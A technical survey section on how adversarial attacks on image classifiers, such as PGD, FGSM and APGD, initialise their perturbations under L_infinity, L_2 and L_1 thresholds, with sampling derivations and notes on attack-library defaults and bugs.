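# Initialisation of Adversarial Perturbations under L_infinity, L_2 and L_1 Norms

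## What a starting point is and where it enters an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives it the wrong label. In image classification, where most of the research takes place, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers produce adversarial examples with algorithms called attacks, which change an image in small steps until the classifier errs, and they use the same algorithms to measure how robust a model is. The starting point of an attack can be the unaltered image (the clean input), a random point close to it, or a point chosen with some knowledge of the model.

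In this section, x is the clean input, y is its correct label and δ (delta) is the perturbation that the attack adds, so the attacked input is x + δ. Croce and Hein (2020) set out the usual definition of an adversarial perturbation in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*: the classifier's highest score at x + δ belongs to a class other than y; the size of δ is at most a threshold ε (epsilon); and x + δ is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The threshold is meant to keep the true label unchanged, so it cannot be too large. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker who can change every pixel value by 0.5 can turn any image into plain grey.

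### Norms, balls and the image box

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm that measures it. Take an image with only three pixel values and the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0):

| Norm | How to compute it | Value for this δ | Usual threshold on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_infinity | largest absolute change | 0.04 | 8/255 (about 0.031) |
| L_2 | square root of the summed squares | 0.05 | 0.5 |
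| L_1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | 12 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. The L_infinity and L_2 thresholds are those of the public leaderboard introduced in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), and the L_1 threshold is the one used in *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021).

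These three thresholds allow different sets of perturbations, none of which contains another. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 is at the L_infinity threshold, but its L_2 norm is about 1.74 and its L_1 norm about 96, both far over their thresholds. Changing one value by 0.5 satisfies the L_2 and L_1 thresholds but is about 16 times the L_infinity threshold.

The set of all perturbations within the threshold is called the ball, whatever its shape. For three pixel values, the L_infinity ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε, because each value can move up or down by as much as ε regardless of the others. The L_2 ball is a solid sphere. The L_1 ball is an octahedron whose six corners lie on the axes, and at each corner only one value changes, by the full threshold. Because of these shapes, L_1 attacks tend to produce sparse perturbations, which change few values, and L_infinity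 attacks tend to produce dense ones.

An attack can use only the part of the ball that keeps x + δ inside the image box, the set of valid images. This changes the L_infinity ball little. The cube becomes a smaller rectangular block, and at 8/255 the box restricts only values that are already nearly black or nearly white. The L_2 ball loses slices wherever a value is close to 0 or 1. The L_1 ball changes drastically, because the box cuts off every corner and the remaining region no longer resembles an octahedron. At a threshold of 12, a corner would change one pixel value by 12, but no value can change by more than 1, so a perturbation that uses the whole threshold has to alter at least twelve values.

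### The attack loop

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard iterative attack and the template for most of its successors. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label, and it climbs that loss:

```
1.  x_0 = x + δ_0                     <-- THE STARTING POINT
2.  for t = 0, 1, ..., T − 1:
3.      g = gradient of the loss at x_t
4.      u = x_t + α · s(g)            (step of size α)
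5.      x_(t+1) = P(u)                (projection)
6.      stop if the classifier errs at x_(t+1)
7.  return the best point found
```

Initialisation happens entirely in line 1, which sets δ_0. A zero start sets δ_0 to zero, and a random start draws it at random from the allowed set. A restart runs lines 1 to 7 again on the same image with a new δ_0.

The function s in line 4 depends on the norm. *Mind the Box*, by Croce and Hein, derives all three versions by finding the perturbation of a given norm that would raise the loss most if the loss were exactly linear. Suppose the gradient is g = (2, −6, 3).

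- Under L_infinity the answer is the sign of the gradient, so the step is α · (1, −1, 1) and the linearised loss rises by 11α.
- Under L_2 it is the gradient divided by its own length, which is 7 here. The step is α · (2/7, −6/7, 3/7), for a rise of 7α.
- Under L_1 the whole step goes into the single largest coordinate: α · (0, −1, 0), for a rise of 6α.

Attacks rarely use the pure L_1 step in practice, because changing one value at a time is very slow when there are 3,072 of them. SLIDE, an L_1 version of PGD that Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, moves many coordinates at once. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) still uses it, with a rule that keeps only gradient entries above the 99th percentile, which would leave about 31 in an image of CIFAR-10's size. The image box is a better reason than speed for moving many coordinates. When the step accounts for the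 box, the steepest step takes the coordinates in order of gradient size and pushes each to the edge of the box until the threshold is used up. Croce and Hein calculate that, for a random image, this step changes more than 2ε coordinates on average, or more than 24 at a threshold of ε = 12.

Line 5 replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For L_infinity, this means clipping each value to its permitted range. For L_2, the attack scales the perturbation down to length ε and then clips to the box. For L_1, it reduces the size of every change by the same amount, dropping those that reach zero. The order of operations matters for L_1. Suppose the threshold is 1, the clean values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and a step has added 1.0 to the first value and 0.4 to the second. Projecting onto the ball alone reduces the changes to 0.8 and 0.2. Clipping to the box then cuts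 the first to 0.1, which leaves an L_1 norm of 0.3. The nearest allowed point has changes of 0.1 and 0.4, with norm 0.5. Earlier L_1 attacks projected and then clipped in this way, and Croce and Hein proved that this method cannot reach part of the allowed set. They also gave an exact projection that takes essentially the same amount of computation. A random δ_0 can also fall outside the image box, so the projection method partly determines where an attack starts.

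Implementations differ in lines 6 and 7. Stopping at the first error is an option in version 2.3.0 of Foolbox, an older release of the attack library, according to its documentation page *Gradient-based attacks*. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations in *AttackBench* and noted that many programs return only their last point, which may not be their best.

Lines 2 to 7 involve no randomness if the classifier is deterministic, so δ_0 determines the whole path. Durgule (2026) makes this explicit in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* for a standard 20-step attack on pictures of clothing, which makes one uniform random draw and then applies deterministic updates. A careful comparison of two attack variants therefore holds the random draws constant, as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* does by giving matched runs the same seed.

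### From the clean input to random starts

The first fast attacks started at the clean input without discussing that choice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one full-size L_infinity step from the clean input x to x + ε · sign(g), where g is the gradient at x. They reasoned that neural networks behave almost linearly around an image. For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, this step gives the worst perturbation within the ε limit, so no other starting point could do better. FGSM raised a logistic regression model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at telling handwritten 3s from 7s.

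Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step many times at a small size and clipped after each one. Their basic iterative method explicitly sets the zeroth image to the clean image, and its schedule relies on that start. With ε = 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, it takes ten steps of size 1, which is enough to move a value from its clean setting to the edge of the ball, but not from one edge to the other, as a badly placed random start might require.

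The case for moving the start came from models that had been trained against FGSM-like attacks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that the loss of such a model curves sharply right around the clean input, so that the gradient there points in a poor direction. They put a small random step in front of the gradient step, splitting the threshold between the two:

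x′ = x + α · sign(random Gaussian noise), then x′ + (ε − α) · sign(gradient at x′).

On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε = 16/256 and half of it used for the random step, they tested a variant that steers towards the least likely class. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3 network, adding the random step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps from the clean input reached only 58.3%, so a random first step helped more than a gradient first step on this model. On a second adversarially trained network, the random step raised the error rate from 21.4% to 37.5%, but two gradient steps raised it further, to 41.6%. On an ordinary Inception v3, the error rate was 69.6% with one gradient step from the clean input, 80.0% with the random step added and 86.3% with two gradient steps. These results are strong evidence about one-step attacks on models trained to resist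 them, but an attack with many steps can escape a small rough patch of the loss surface in other ways.

A month later, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the multi-step attack from uniformly random points in the L_infinity ball, which became the standard recipe. *NERO-Net* (2026) still describes PGD as usually starting from a randomly perturbed input. But attacks called PGD do not always start from a random point. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) includes both the clean input and a random start in its definition of PGD, and PGD in Foolbox 2.3.0 started from the clean input by default. Carlini and colleagues regard the basic iterative method and PGD as nearly identical apart from the first random step, and advise against counting them as two different tests.

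The random step by itself does almost nothing to fool the model. As Goodfellow and colleagues observed, random noise is on average orthogonal to any fixed direction, including the gradient, so it barely changes a near-linear loss. The step is useful because it changes which part of the loss surface the attack climbs.

### Why the end depends on the beginning

The loss of a neural network is not concave in its input and has many local maxima, so the starting point determines which maximum an attack with small steps climbs towards. If the loss were concave, every uphill path would lead to the same maximum loss, and the starting point would affect only how many steps the attack takes.

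An attack that starts from zero perturbation can miss a perturbation that would succeed. Suppose the attack can change a single pixel value by anything between −ε and ε. The loss has a low peak on the right, where the classifier is still correct, and a high peak on the left, where it errs. The minimum between them is at −0.2ε, and at the clean input the loss increases to the right. A zero start therefore ends on the low peak every time, and neither more steps nor identical repeats will help. A uniform random start has a 0.8ε/2ε, or 40%, chance of landing left of the minimum, from which the attack climbs to the high peak and succeeds.

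Mądry and colleagues tested whether real networks look like this, using handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and CIFAR-10. For each of five images per dataset, they started PGD from 100,000 random points. The maxima it reached were distinct, about as far apart as random points in the ball, with lower loss between them. The loss at these maxima was nearly the same, without outliers. So on those models the starting point determined which maximum the attack reached but had little effect on the loss there. They noted that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist, since such a sample would miss regions that gradient paths seldom enter.

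Large steps also make an attack's end point depend less on its starting point. APGD (Auto-PGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, begins with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and halves it when progress stalls. Its early iterations can therefore cross low-loss regions where smaller steps would get stuck.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, according to Croce and colleagues, so evaluators run attacks and count the inputs that survive. A successful attack proves that an input is not robust, because anyone can feed the altered image to the model and see the error, but a failed attack shows only that the search found no error along one path from one starting point. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value,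 and further runs can lower it but never raise it.

The gap can be large. When Croce and Hein re-tested over 50 published models with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that includes APGD, they lowered the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. But a poor start is only one of several causes of an overestimate, and they traced PGD's failures chiefly to its fixed step size and its loss function. In one model, the gradient was so close to zero that the computer rounded it to zero in almost every coordinate, which left line 4 with almost no gradient to use. Dividing the logits, the raw class scores, by a constant was enough to make the attack work again.

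### Fixed thresholds and smallest perturbations

PGD searches for the perturbation δ that maximises the loss within a preset budget ε. Other attacks search for the smallest δ that makes the classifier err. Cinà and colleagues call these two families FixedBudget and MinNorm. Evaluators score a FixedBudget attack by its success rate at ε, and a MinNorm attack by the mean or median size of the perturbations it finds.

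A minimum-norm attack yields one distance per image, and sorting those distances gives the robust accuracy at every threshold from a single run. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* uses its minimum-norm attack, FMN, this way, checking each result against several thresholds afterwards, while SLIDE and the L_1 version of APGD work at a threshold fixed in advance. Conversely, one can search for the smallest perturbation by repeating a fixed-threshold attack at larger and smaller values of ε, as Foolbox 2.3.0 did by default.

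An attack with a fixed threshold can draw its starting point δ_0 from the ball that the threshold defines. A minimum-norm attack has no such ball, so it must set the scale of δ_0 another way. The FAB attack, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), bases it on the smallest successful perturbation found so far.

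## Choosing the starting point for an L_infinity threshold

An L_infinity threshold limits the change to each pixel value separately, so an attack can choose each coordinate of the starting perturbation δ_0 independently. This makes random starts easier under L_infinity than under L_2 or L_1, and attack libraries need only a line or two of code for them.

### Five starting rules

Leaving the image box aside for the moment, these are the usual ways to set coordinate i of δ_0:

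```
Zero start       δ_i = 0
Tiny Gaussian    δ_i = 0.001 · n_i           n_i from a standard normal distribution
Uniform          δ_i = u_i                   u_i uniform between −ε and ε
Random signs     δ_i = α · sign(n_i)         α smaller than ε
APGD             δ_i = ε · t_i / max_j|t_j|  t_i uniform between −1 and 1
```

Attack libraries often use a single option to choose between the zero start and the uniform start. The documentation of CleverHans, an early attack library, describes one PGD function that implements Kurakin's basic iterative method with the random start off and Mądry's PGD with it on. The random start is on by default in CleverHans and in Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, but it was off by default for PGD in Foolbox 2.3.0. A paper that reports "PGD with default settings" therefore has to name the library for readers to know where the attack started.

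CleverHans also lets the user set a separate radius for the random draw. It then clips the noise to the ε-ball, so a radius of 2ε puts about half of the coordinates exactly at −ε or ε.

A coding error can also make a random start deterministic. A PyTorch port of the CleverHans attack, IRT SystemX's *robustML/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/projected_gradient_descent.py*, has an optional argument for the range of the noise. If the user leaves it out, the code is meant to draw between −ε and ε, but the minus sign applies only to the optional argument. Both bounds are then ε, so every coordinate of the noise is ε. The attack and all its restarts therefore begin at the same slightly brighter copy of the image. Passing the range explicitly avoids the error.

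The random-sign rule comes from R+FGSM, the one-step attack of Tramèr and colleagues. It moves every coordinate by the same amount α with a random sign, so δ_0 is always a corner of a smaller cube inside the ball. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) object in *Batch-in-Batch* that this excludes most points of the ball as starting points. They describe how later one-step training methods replaced the random signs with uniform noise, and then with noise wider than the threshold.

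Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM attack splits the threshold ε equally between a random sign step and a gradient sign step. Each coordinate ends at ±ε from its clean value if the two signs agree and returns to its clean value if they disagree. The signs agree on about half of the coordinates, so on a perfectly linear loss R+FGSM would increase the loss only half as much as a full gradient step from the clean input. It nevertheless fooled all five ImageNet networks in the test more often than the full step did, including three with no adversarial training. The better gradient at the displaced point more than made up for the smaller gradient step. However, Tramèr and colleagues found that perturbations made with the random step transferred less well to other models.

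*Torchattacks* (2020), the library's paper, presents R+FGSM with several gradient steps and uses two in its example, so a result reported as R+FGSM may not come from a one-step attack.

APGD's starting rule is nearly the same as the uniform start. A copy of AutoAttack's source code on Hugging Face draws each coordinate between −1 and 1, divides them all by the largest absolute value, and multiplies by ε. The Torchattacks version of APGD does the same. With 3,072 coordinates, the largest absolute value averages 3,072/3,073, so the division stretches the noise by about 0.03%. The division matters only for inputs with very few coordinates, such as three, where it stretches the noise by 50% on average.

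Both versions of this code reset the random seed to 0 at each call by default, so a second call on the same images repeats the old starting points. New ones require a different seed or more restarts. The AutoAttack copy also accepts a custom starting point, but its main function, `perturb`, ignores that argument. Only the inner function that performs a single run uses it. That function clips the custom point to the image box without checking the threshold, so a misclassified starting point outside the ball would count as a successful attack.

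### When a zero start cannot move

For some losses, a zero start fails on every image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose inner attack does not use the correct label. The attack searches for a perturbed input that makes the classifier's output differ as much as possible from its output on the clean input.

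Write p for the class probabilities at the clean input and q for those at the perturbed input. With cross-entropy as the measure of difference, the attack maximises

−(p_1 log q_1 + p_2 log q_2 + … + p_K log q_K).

The derivative of this loss with respect to the logits is q − p. At the clean input, q equals p and the loss is at its minimum, so the gradient with respect to the image is zero. PGD steps along the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so an attack that starts there never moves. The ordinary cross-entropy loss avoids this because its derivative has the correct label in place of p, and q equals the label only if the classifier is completely certain.

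TRADES therefore starts from x + 0.001 · n, where n is standard Gaussian noise. In the CIFAR-10 experiments the threshold was 0.031 and the step size 0.007, so the noise was small compared with one step. Such small noise is enough because, close to the clean input, the loss is approximately ½ δᵀHδ plus a constant, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient is then Hδ, so noise ten times smaller gives a gradient ten times smaller with the same signs, and an L_infinity step uses only the signs. The size of the noise hardly matters unless it is so small that rounding errors become comparable to the gradient.

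The same failure occurs in any evaluation that maximises a difference between clean and perturbed outputs, and the same noise prevents it. Noise is much less reliable when a very confident model's gradient rounds to zero, because the gradient usually rounds to zero at points around the clean input too.

### Keeping the start inside the image box

A random perturbation can push dark pixels below 0 and bright ones above 1. A comment in Royal Bank of Canada's *advertorch / attacks / utils.py*, part of the bank's attack library, lists three ways to deal with this for L_infinity:

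1. Work out the permitted range of each pixel value, from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε), and draw uniformly from it. This samples the allowed set exactly.
2. Draw uniformly from the ball, then clip the result to the image box.
3. Draw a whole random image from the image box, then truncate its difference from x to the ball.

The advertorch code uses the second method, as do CleverHans, Torchattacks and AutoAttack. The methods agree closely only when the clean pixel is far from black and white and the third method is left out of the comparison. For ε = 8/255 they give these starting perturbations:

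| Method | Pixel at 0 (black) | Pixel at 0.5 (mid-grey) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rectangle | uniform between 0 and 8/255 | uniform between −8/255 and 8/255 |
| Ball, then clip | exactly 0 half the time, otherwise uniform up to 8/255 | uniform between −8/255 and 8/255 |
| Box, then truncate | exactly 8/255 about 97% of the time | exactly −8/255 or 8/255 about 94% of the time |

Clipping leaves half of the black pixels unchanged, because half of the draws are negative and clipping returns those pixels to 0. The average change to a black pixel is 2/255 with clipping and 4/255 with the exact rectangle. The two methods will differ little on a photograph with few extreme values. On handwritten digits, which are mostly black background, clipping leaves a large part of the image unchanged.

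Truncating a random image to the L_infinity ball leaves nearly every coordinate on the edge of the ball, because a random value between 0 and 1 rarely falls within 8/255 of the clean one. The resulting perturbation resembles random signs multiplied by ε, but the balance of signs depends on the pixel values. For a pixel value x_i between ε and 1 − ε, the average change is ε(1 − 2x_i), which brightens dark pixels and darkens bright ones. The attack therefore starts from a noisy version of the image with slightly lower contrast.

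Sampling from the exact rectangle is the cleanest choice and takes almost no extra computation, but a clipped start is also a valid point within the threshold. Clipping one coordinate does not restrict the others under L_infinity, and a pixel clipped to 0 can still increase at the first gradient step. CleverHans has an option to ignore gradient entries that would push pixels outside the image box. This does not affect the other pixels when the attack uses sign steps, but it would under L_2, where the step's length is shared across all coordinates.

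### How far a random start moves the loss

Take a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 pixel values and ε = 8/255, and ignore the image box. A uniform coordinate has a standard deviation of ε/√3, so the L_2 length of the starting perturbation is close to

ε · √(d/3) = (8/255) · 32 ≈ 1.00.

A corner of the ball, where every coordinate is at ±ε, has L_2 length ε · √d ≈ 1.74. In so many dimensions, the length of a uniform draw typically varies by less than 1%, so a uniform start is almost never close to the clean input or to a corner. Two independent uniform starts are about 1.42 apart.

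That is a long way for a perturbation to go, but nearly all of the movement is in directions that do not affect the loss much. To first order, the loss changes by g · δ_0, where g is the gradient at the clean input. Suppose that a starting rule draws the coordinates independently and symmetrically around zero, each with standard deviation σ. The average change is then zero, and because the variances of independent terms add up,

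standard deviation of g · δ_0 = σ · √(g_1² + … + g_d²) = σ · ‖g‖_2.

The largest first-order change that any perturbation in the ball can produce comes from moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of its gradient:

maximum of g · δ = ε · (|g_1| + … + |g_d|) = ε · ‖g‖_1.

Dividing the first by the second gives the typical effect of a random start as a share of what an attack could achieve:

ratio = (σ/ε) · ‖g‖_2 / ‖g‖_1.

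If all gradient coordinates have the same size, ‖g‖_2 / ‖g‖_1 equals 1/√d. For the uniform start the ratio is then 1/√(3d) = 1/√9,216, or exactly 1/96. The other rules differ only in σ:

| Start | L_2 length | Typical first-order change, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.001 | 0.06 | 1/1,739 |
| Random signs, α = ε/2 | 0.87 | 1/111 |
| Uniform, or APGD's rule | 1.00 | 1/96 |
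| Random corner of the ball | 1.74 | 1/55 |

Real gradients are uneven, which makes the ratio larger. For a uniform start, it is about 1/77 if the gradient coordinates follow a normal distribution, about 1/17 if 100 coordinates share the whole gradient equally, and 1/√3, or 58%, in the extreme case where one coordinate holds the whole gradient.

Drawing more starting points and keeping the one with the highest loss makes little difference. With equal gradient coordinates, the best of 100,000 uniform draws would be a little over four standard deviations above the average, which is less than 5% of the maximum possible increase in loss. A single gradient step of 2/255 gains 25% of that maximum.

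*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) applies the same fact about averages to attacks with access only to the predicted label. A symmetric random direction matches a fixed pattern of signs in half of the coordinates on average, so its expected alignment with that pattern is zero. This is a serious handicap without a gradient to follow, so such attacks often start from structured patterns such as stripes.

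The calculation leaves out curvature. To second order, independent noise raises the average loss by ½σ² times the sum of the second derivatives (the trace of H), which can be appreciable where the loss bends sharply around the clean input. The estimate is therefore least reliable for models trained on one-step attacks. It fits the networks that Mądry and colleagues examined, where even the low points between the maxima that PGD found had considerably higher loss than a random point in the ball.

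### Where the start does matter

If the start barely moves the loss, it can only help by changing the steps that follow. APGD shows this in its purest form. Wherever a coordinate begins, the first step of 2ε takes it to the edge of the ball or beyond, and the projection returns it to the edge. After one step the attacked input is therefore

x_1 = x + ε · sign(gradient at x_0), clipped to the image box,

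for every coordinate whose gradient is not zero. The position of the random start has disappeared, and what remains is the pattern of gradient signs at that point. A zero start would make x_1 the ordinary FGSM point. A random start makes it an FGSM point computed from a gradient somewhere else in the ball.

APGD then keeps taking large steps, in a phase that Croce and Hein describe as a search for good initial points. With a budget of 100 iterations, the attack first checks after 22 iterations whether to halve its step size. Whenever it halves the step size, it returns to the best point found so far. The finer local search therefore starts from a point selected by its loss, which the original random draw influences only indirectly.

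Ordinary PGD takes smaller steps and depends on its start for longer. A random start needs a longer schedule than a zero start because a coordinate may have to travel almost 2ε, instead of at most ε, to reach the correct edge of the ball. The defaults in Torchattacks allow for this, since ten steps of 2/255 cover 20/255 and the ball is 16/255 wide. The usage example in the same documentation takes ten steps of 1/255, so 37.5% of the coordinates start too far away to reach the correct edge, even if the gradient keeps the same sign throughout. On a linear loss, the attack would miss about 14% of the possible increase in loss, while a zero start with the same schedule would achieve all of it. The problem is milder in CleverHans, where the default ten steps of 0.05 cover 0.5 of a ball 0.6 wide and one coordinate in six cannot reach the correct edge.

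Under a short schedule, a zero start can therefore outperform a random start for a reason unrelated to the shape of the loss. A comparison of the two means little unless the number of steps times the step size is at least 2ε.

Once the schedule is long enough, the argument for a random start is that the clean gradient is a poor guide to where an attack ends. Tramèr and colleagues compared the perturbation from one gradient step with the one from an iterative attack on the same image. The average cosine similarity between the two (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.13 on an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 on the adversarially trained version. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that point against the clean gradient, so they would lower the loss if it were linear. An attack that starts at zero always takes its first step along the clean gradient. It may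 still reach such a perturbation later, but starting elsewhere provides a different route to it.

A PGD run with a fixed step size can also fall into a cycle, a problem studied in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). Because the updates are deterministic, a run that returns to an earlier point repeats the same loop until its iterations run out. The paper's method detects these loops and stops attacking the image, which often cut the number of iterations by a factor of ten on several ImageNet models without weakening the attack. Sign steps make repetition possible because they confine each coordinate to a few values. With ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a zero start can put a mid-grey pixel at only nine levels. A uniform start shifts those levels by a random amount, but a coordinate returns to the original nine once it reaches the edge of the ball.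 Further steps are useless once a run is in a cycle, but a new starting point may still lead to a misclassification.

In recent evaluations, a single random start is adequate for some purposes and too weak for others. Durgule uses one random start per image to study the path of an attack, but uses three and keeps the worst result when reporting robust accuracy. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two kinds of attention, a component of transformer networks. Rerunning PGD with three random starts per input raised its success rates on all four datasets, so a single start had overstated the models' robustness. Differential attention was still the more sensitive of the two to small perturbations, so one start was enough to rank the models.

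An evaluator who uses several starts need not draw them independently. Wu and colleagues adapt Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small set of points evenly. For three starts, it divides the range from −ε to ε into three equal parts for each coordinate, assigns the parts to the starts in random order, and draws a uniform value within each part. Each start on its own is still uniform over the ball, but no two starts share a part in any coordinate. For the CIFAR-10 example, this increases the typical distance between two starts from 1.42 to 1.71. Wu and colleagues designed the scheme for adversarial training. A greater distance between starts does not guarantee that the attacks will end at different maxima.

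## Choosing the starting point for an L_2 threshold

An L_2 threshold ε limits the combined length of all the changes in the starting perturbation δ_0, so a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room for the others. With ε = 0.5, changing one pixel value by 0.4 limits the combined length of all the other changes to 0.3. The L_infinity method of drawing each coordinate independently between −ε and ε is therefore unsuitable, because the resulting δ_0 can be longer than ε.

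### Drawing a uniform point from the ball

For a CIFAR-10 image, drawing each coordinate independently and uniformly from [−ε, ε] gives a perturbation about ε · √(3,072/3) = 32ε long, far outside the L_2 ball of radius ε. Redrawing until a perturbation lands inside the ball is impractical because the success rate falls rapidly with dimension. The rate is 79% in two dimensions, and Extreme Learning's *How to generate uniformly random points on n-spheres and in n-balls* (2019) puts it below 0.25% in ten. In 3,072 dimensions, it is about 1 in 10^4390.

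Scaling the uniform vector down to length ε leaves its direction unevenly distributed. In two dimensions, the vector is drawn from a square, whose corners are farther from the centre than the middles of its sides. More of the square's area therefore lies towards the corners, and the scaled vector is twice as likely to point along a diagonal as along an axis.

The correct procedure draws the direction and the radius separately:

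```
1.  n   = d independent standard normal numbers
2.  v   = n / ‖n‖_2           (direction)
3.  r   = ε · U^(1/d)         (radius; U is uniform between 0 and 1)
4.  δ_0 = r · v
```

The first two lines are a method that *A simple algorithm for uniform sampling on the surface of a hypersphere* (2022) credits to Muller. They work because the probability density of n is proportional to

exp(−n_1²/2) · exp(−n_2²/2) · … · exp(−n_d²/2) = exp(−‖n‖_2²/2),

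which depends only on the length of n, so every direction is equally likely. Line 3 follows from the volume of the ball. The volume within radius r grows as r^d, so a uniform point lies within radius r with probability (r/ε)^d. Setting this probability equal to U and solving for r gives ε · U^(1/d).

Points sampled uniformly from the L_2 ball have an average radius of ε · d/(d + 1). This is 0.75ε in three dimensions and 0.9997ε for d = 3,072. In the latter case, more than 95% of the points lie in the outermost 0.1% of the radius, and the chance that a point lies within 0.99ε of the centre is about 4 in 10^14. An attack can therefore skip line 3, set r = ε and sample the surface of the ball, with almost no effect on where it starts.

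Drawing d + 2 independent standard normal numbers, scaling the vector to length ε and discarding any two coordinates also gives a uniform point in the d-dimensional L_2 ball of radius ε, without sampling a radius separately. *Efficiently sampling vectors and coordinates from the n-sphere and n-ball* (Voelker, Gosmann and Stewart, 2017) gives a short proof. The length of the remaining vector divided by ε has the same distribution as U^(1/d), where U is uniform on [0, 1].

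A variant replaces the sum of the squares of the two extra normal numbers with a single exponential random number, which must have a mean of 2 to match that sum. Extreme Learning's text gives the correct rate of 1/2, but its sample code passes 0.5 to a NumPy function that takes the mean instead of the rate, so the points fall too close to the surface. This error matters in two or three dimensions but is negligible in 3,072.

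### What the libraries do

APGD starts on the surface of the L_2 ball. The AutoAttack copy on Hugging Face and the Torchattacks version both scale a Gaussian vector to length ε and then clip the image to the valid pixel range. According to the documentation of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an attack library by Sheatsley and colleagues, most L_2 implementations available online do the same.

Other libraries sample the whole ball. Foolbox documents its random start as a point within the ε-ball. MIT's *Source code for rai_toolbox.perturbations.init* (2023) uses the shortcut that discards two coordinates, and SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.data.lp_uniform_sampling* uses the exponential variant. For images, these starts are practically the same as APGD's.

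The L_2 PGD attack in Torchattacks takes a Gaussian direction and multiplies it by a radius drawn uniformly between 0 and ε. The resulting points are uniform in radius but not in volume, although a comment in the code describes each as "a uniformly random point". The average length of the starting perturbation is ε/2, and half of the starts lie within that distance of the clean image. For a 32×32 colour image, this region holds about 1 part in 10^925 of the ball's volume. The attack is valid because every start is within the threshold, but a paper that describes the method as uniform sampling from the L_2 ball is incorrect.

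Royal Bank of Canada's advertorch begins with a random image, drawing every pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1. It then subtracts the clean image and scales the difference down to length ε if it is longer. According to a comment in the code, true uniform sampling would mean drawing uniformly from the intersection of a ball and a cube, which is hard.

In practice, the difference between the random image and the original is always longer than the L_2 threshold. For a pixel value x_i, the squared difference averages 1/12 + (0.5 − x_i)², so a random image is about 16 away from a completely mid-grey CIFAR-10 image and 32 away from a black one, both far above the threshold of 0.5. Every start therefore lands on the surface of the L_2 ball, as APGD's does, but the directions are not evenly spread.

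The average difference between a random value and x_i is 0.5 − x_i, so the start tilts towards mid-grey. Let m be the average of (0.5 − x_i)² over the image. The tilt then accounts for this share of the squared length of δ_0:

m / (m + 1/12).

For an image whose pixel values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, m is 1/16 and the share is 3/7, or 43%. For a black image it is 75%. The starting image in the first case is a blend of 97.6% clean image and 2.4% random image, so the loss of contrast looks slight, but it makes up a large part of the perturbation, which is itself small. Foolbox has a separate attack that only reduces contrast towards mid-grey, and advertorch's random start includes a small amount of the same effect.

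The tilt also makes restarts less varied. Two independent Gaussian starts on the surface are nearly perpendicular and about 1.41ε apart. Two advertorch starts share a tilt, so they are about 1.07ε apart on the image with m = 1/16 and 0.71ε apart on a black image.

### Length lost to clipping

On a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 0.5, a typical coordinate of a surface start is only ε/√d ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3 levels on the scale of 0 to 255. Clipping to the image box therefore affects only pixel values very close to black or white. As under L_infinity, clipping cancels half of the draws at pixels that are exactly black or white, which here removes half of their squared length on average. If a share q of the pixel values is exactly 0 or 1, the clipped start has a length of about

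ε · √(1 − q/2).

That is 0.95ε when 20% of the values are at an extreme, 0.77ε at 80%, and close to 0.71ε for an image made almost entirely of black pixels. Advertorch avoids this loss because its start lies on the straight line between two valid images, where every point is also a valid image.

An attack with a Gaussian start can also recover the full length. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, derive the factor η by which to multiply a noise vector so that its length is exactly ε after clipping. Earlier code had found this factor by repeated trial. Their method uses the fact that the squared length after clipping is

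the sum over all i of min(η² · n_i², s_i²),

where s_i is the distance from x_i to the edge of the box in the direction of the noise. As η² increases, each term rises in a straight line until its pixel reaches the edge and then stays constant. Sorting the pixels by the point at which they reach the edge makes it possible to solve for η directly.

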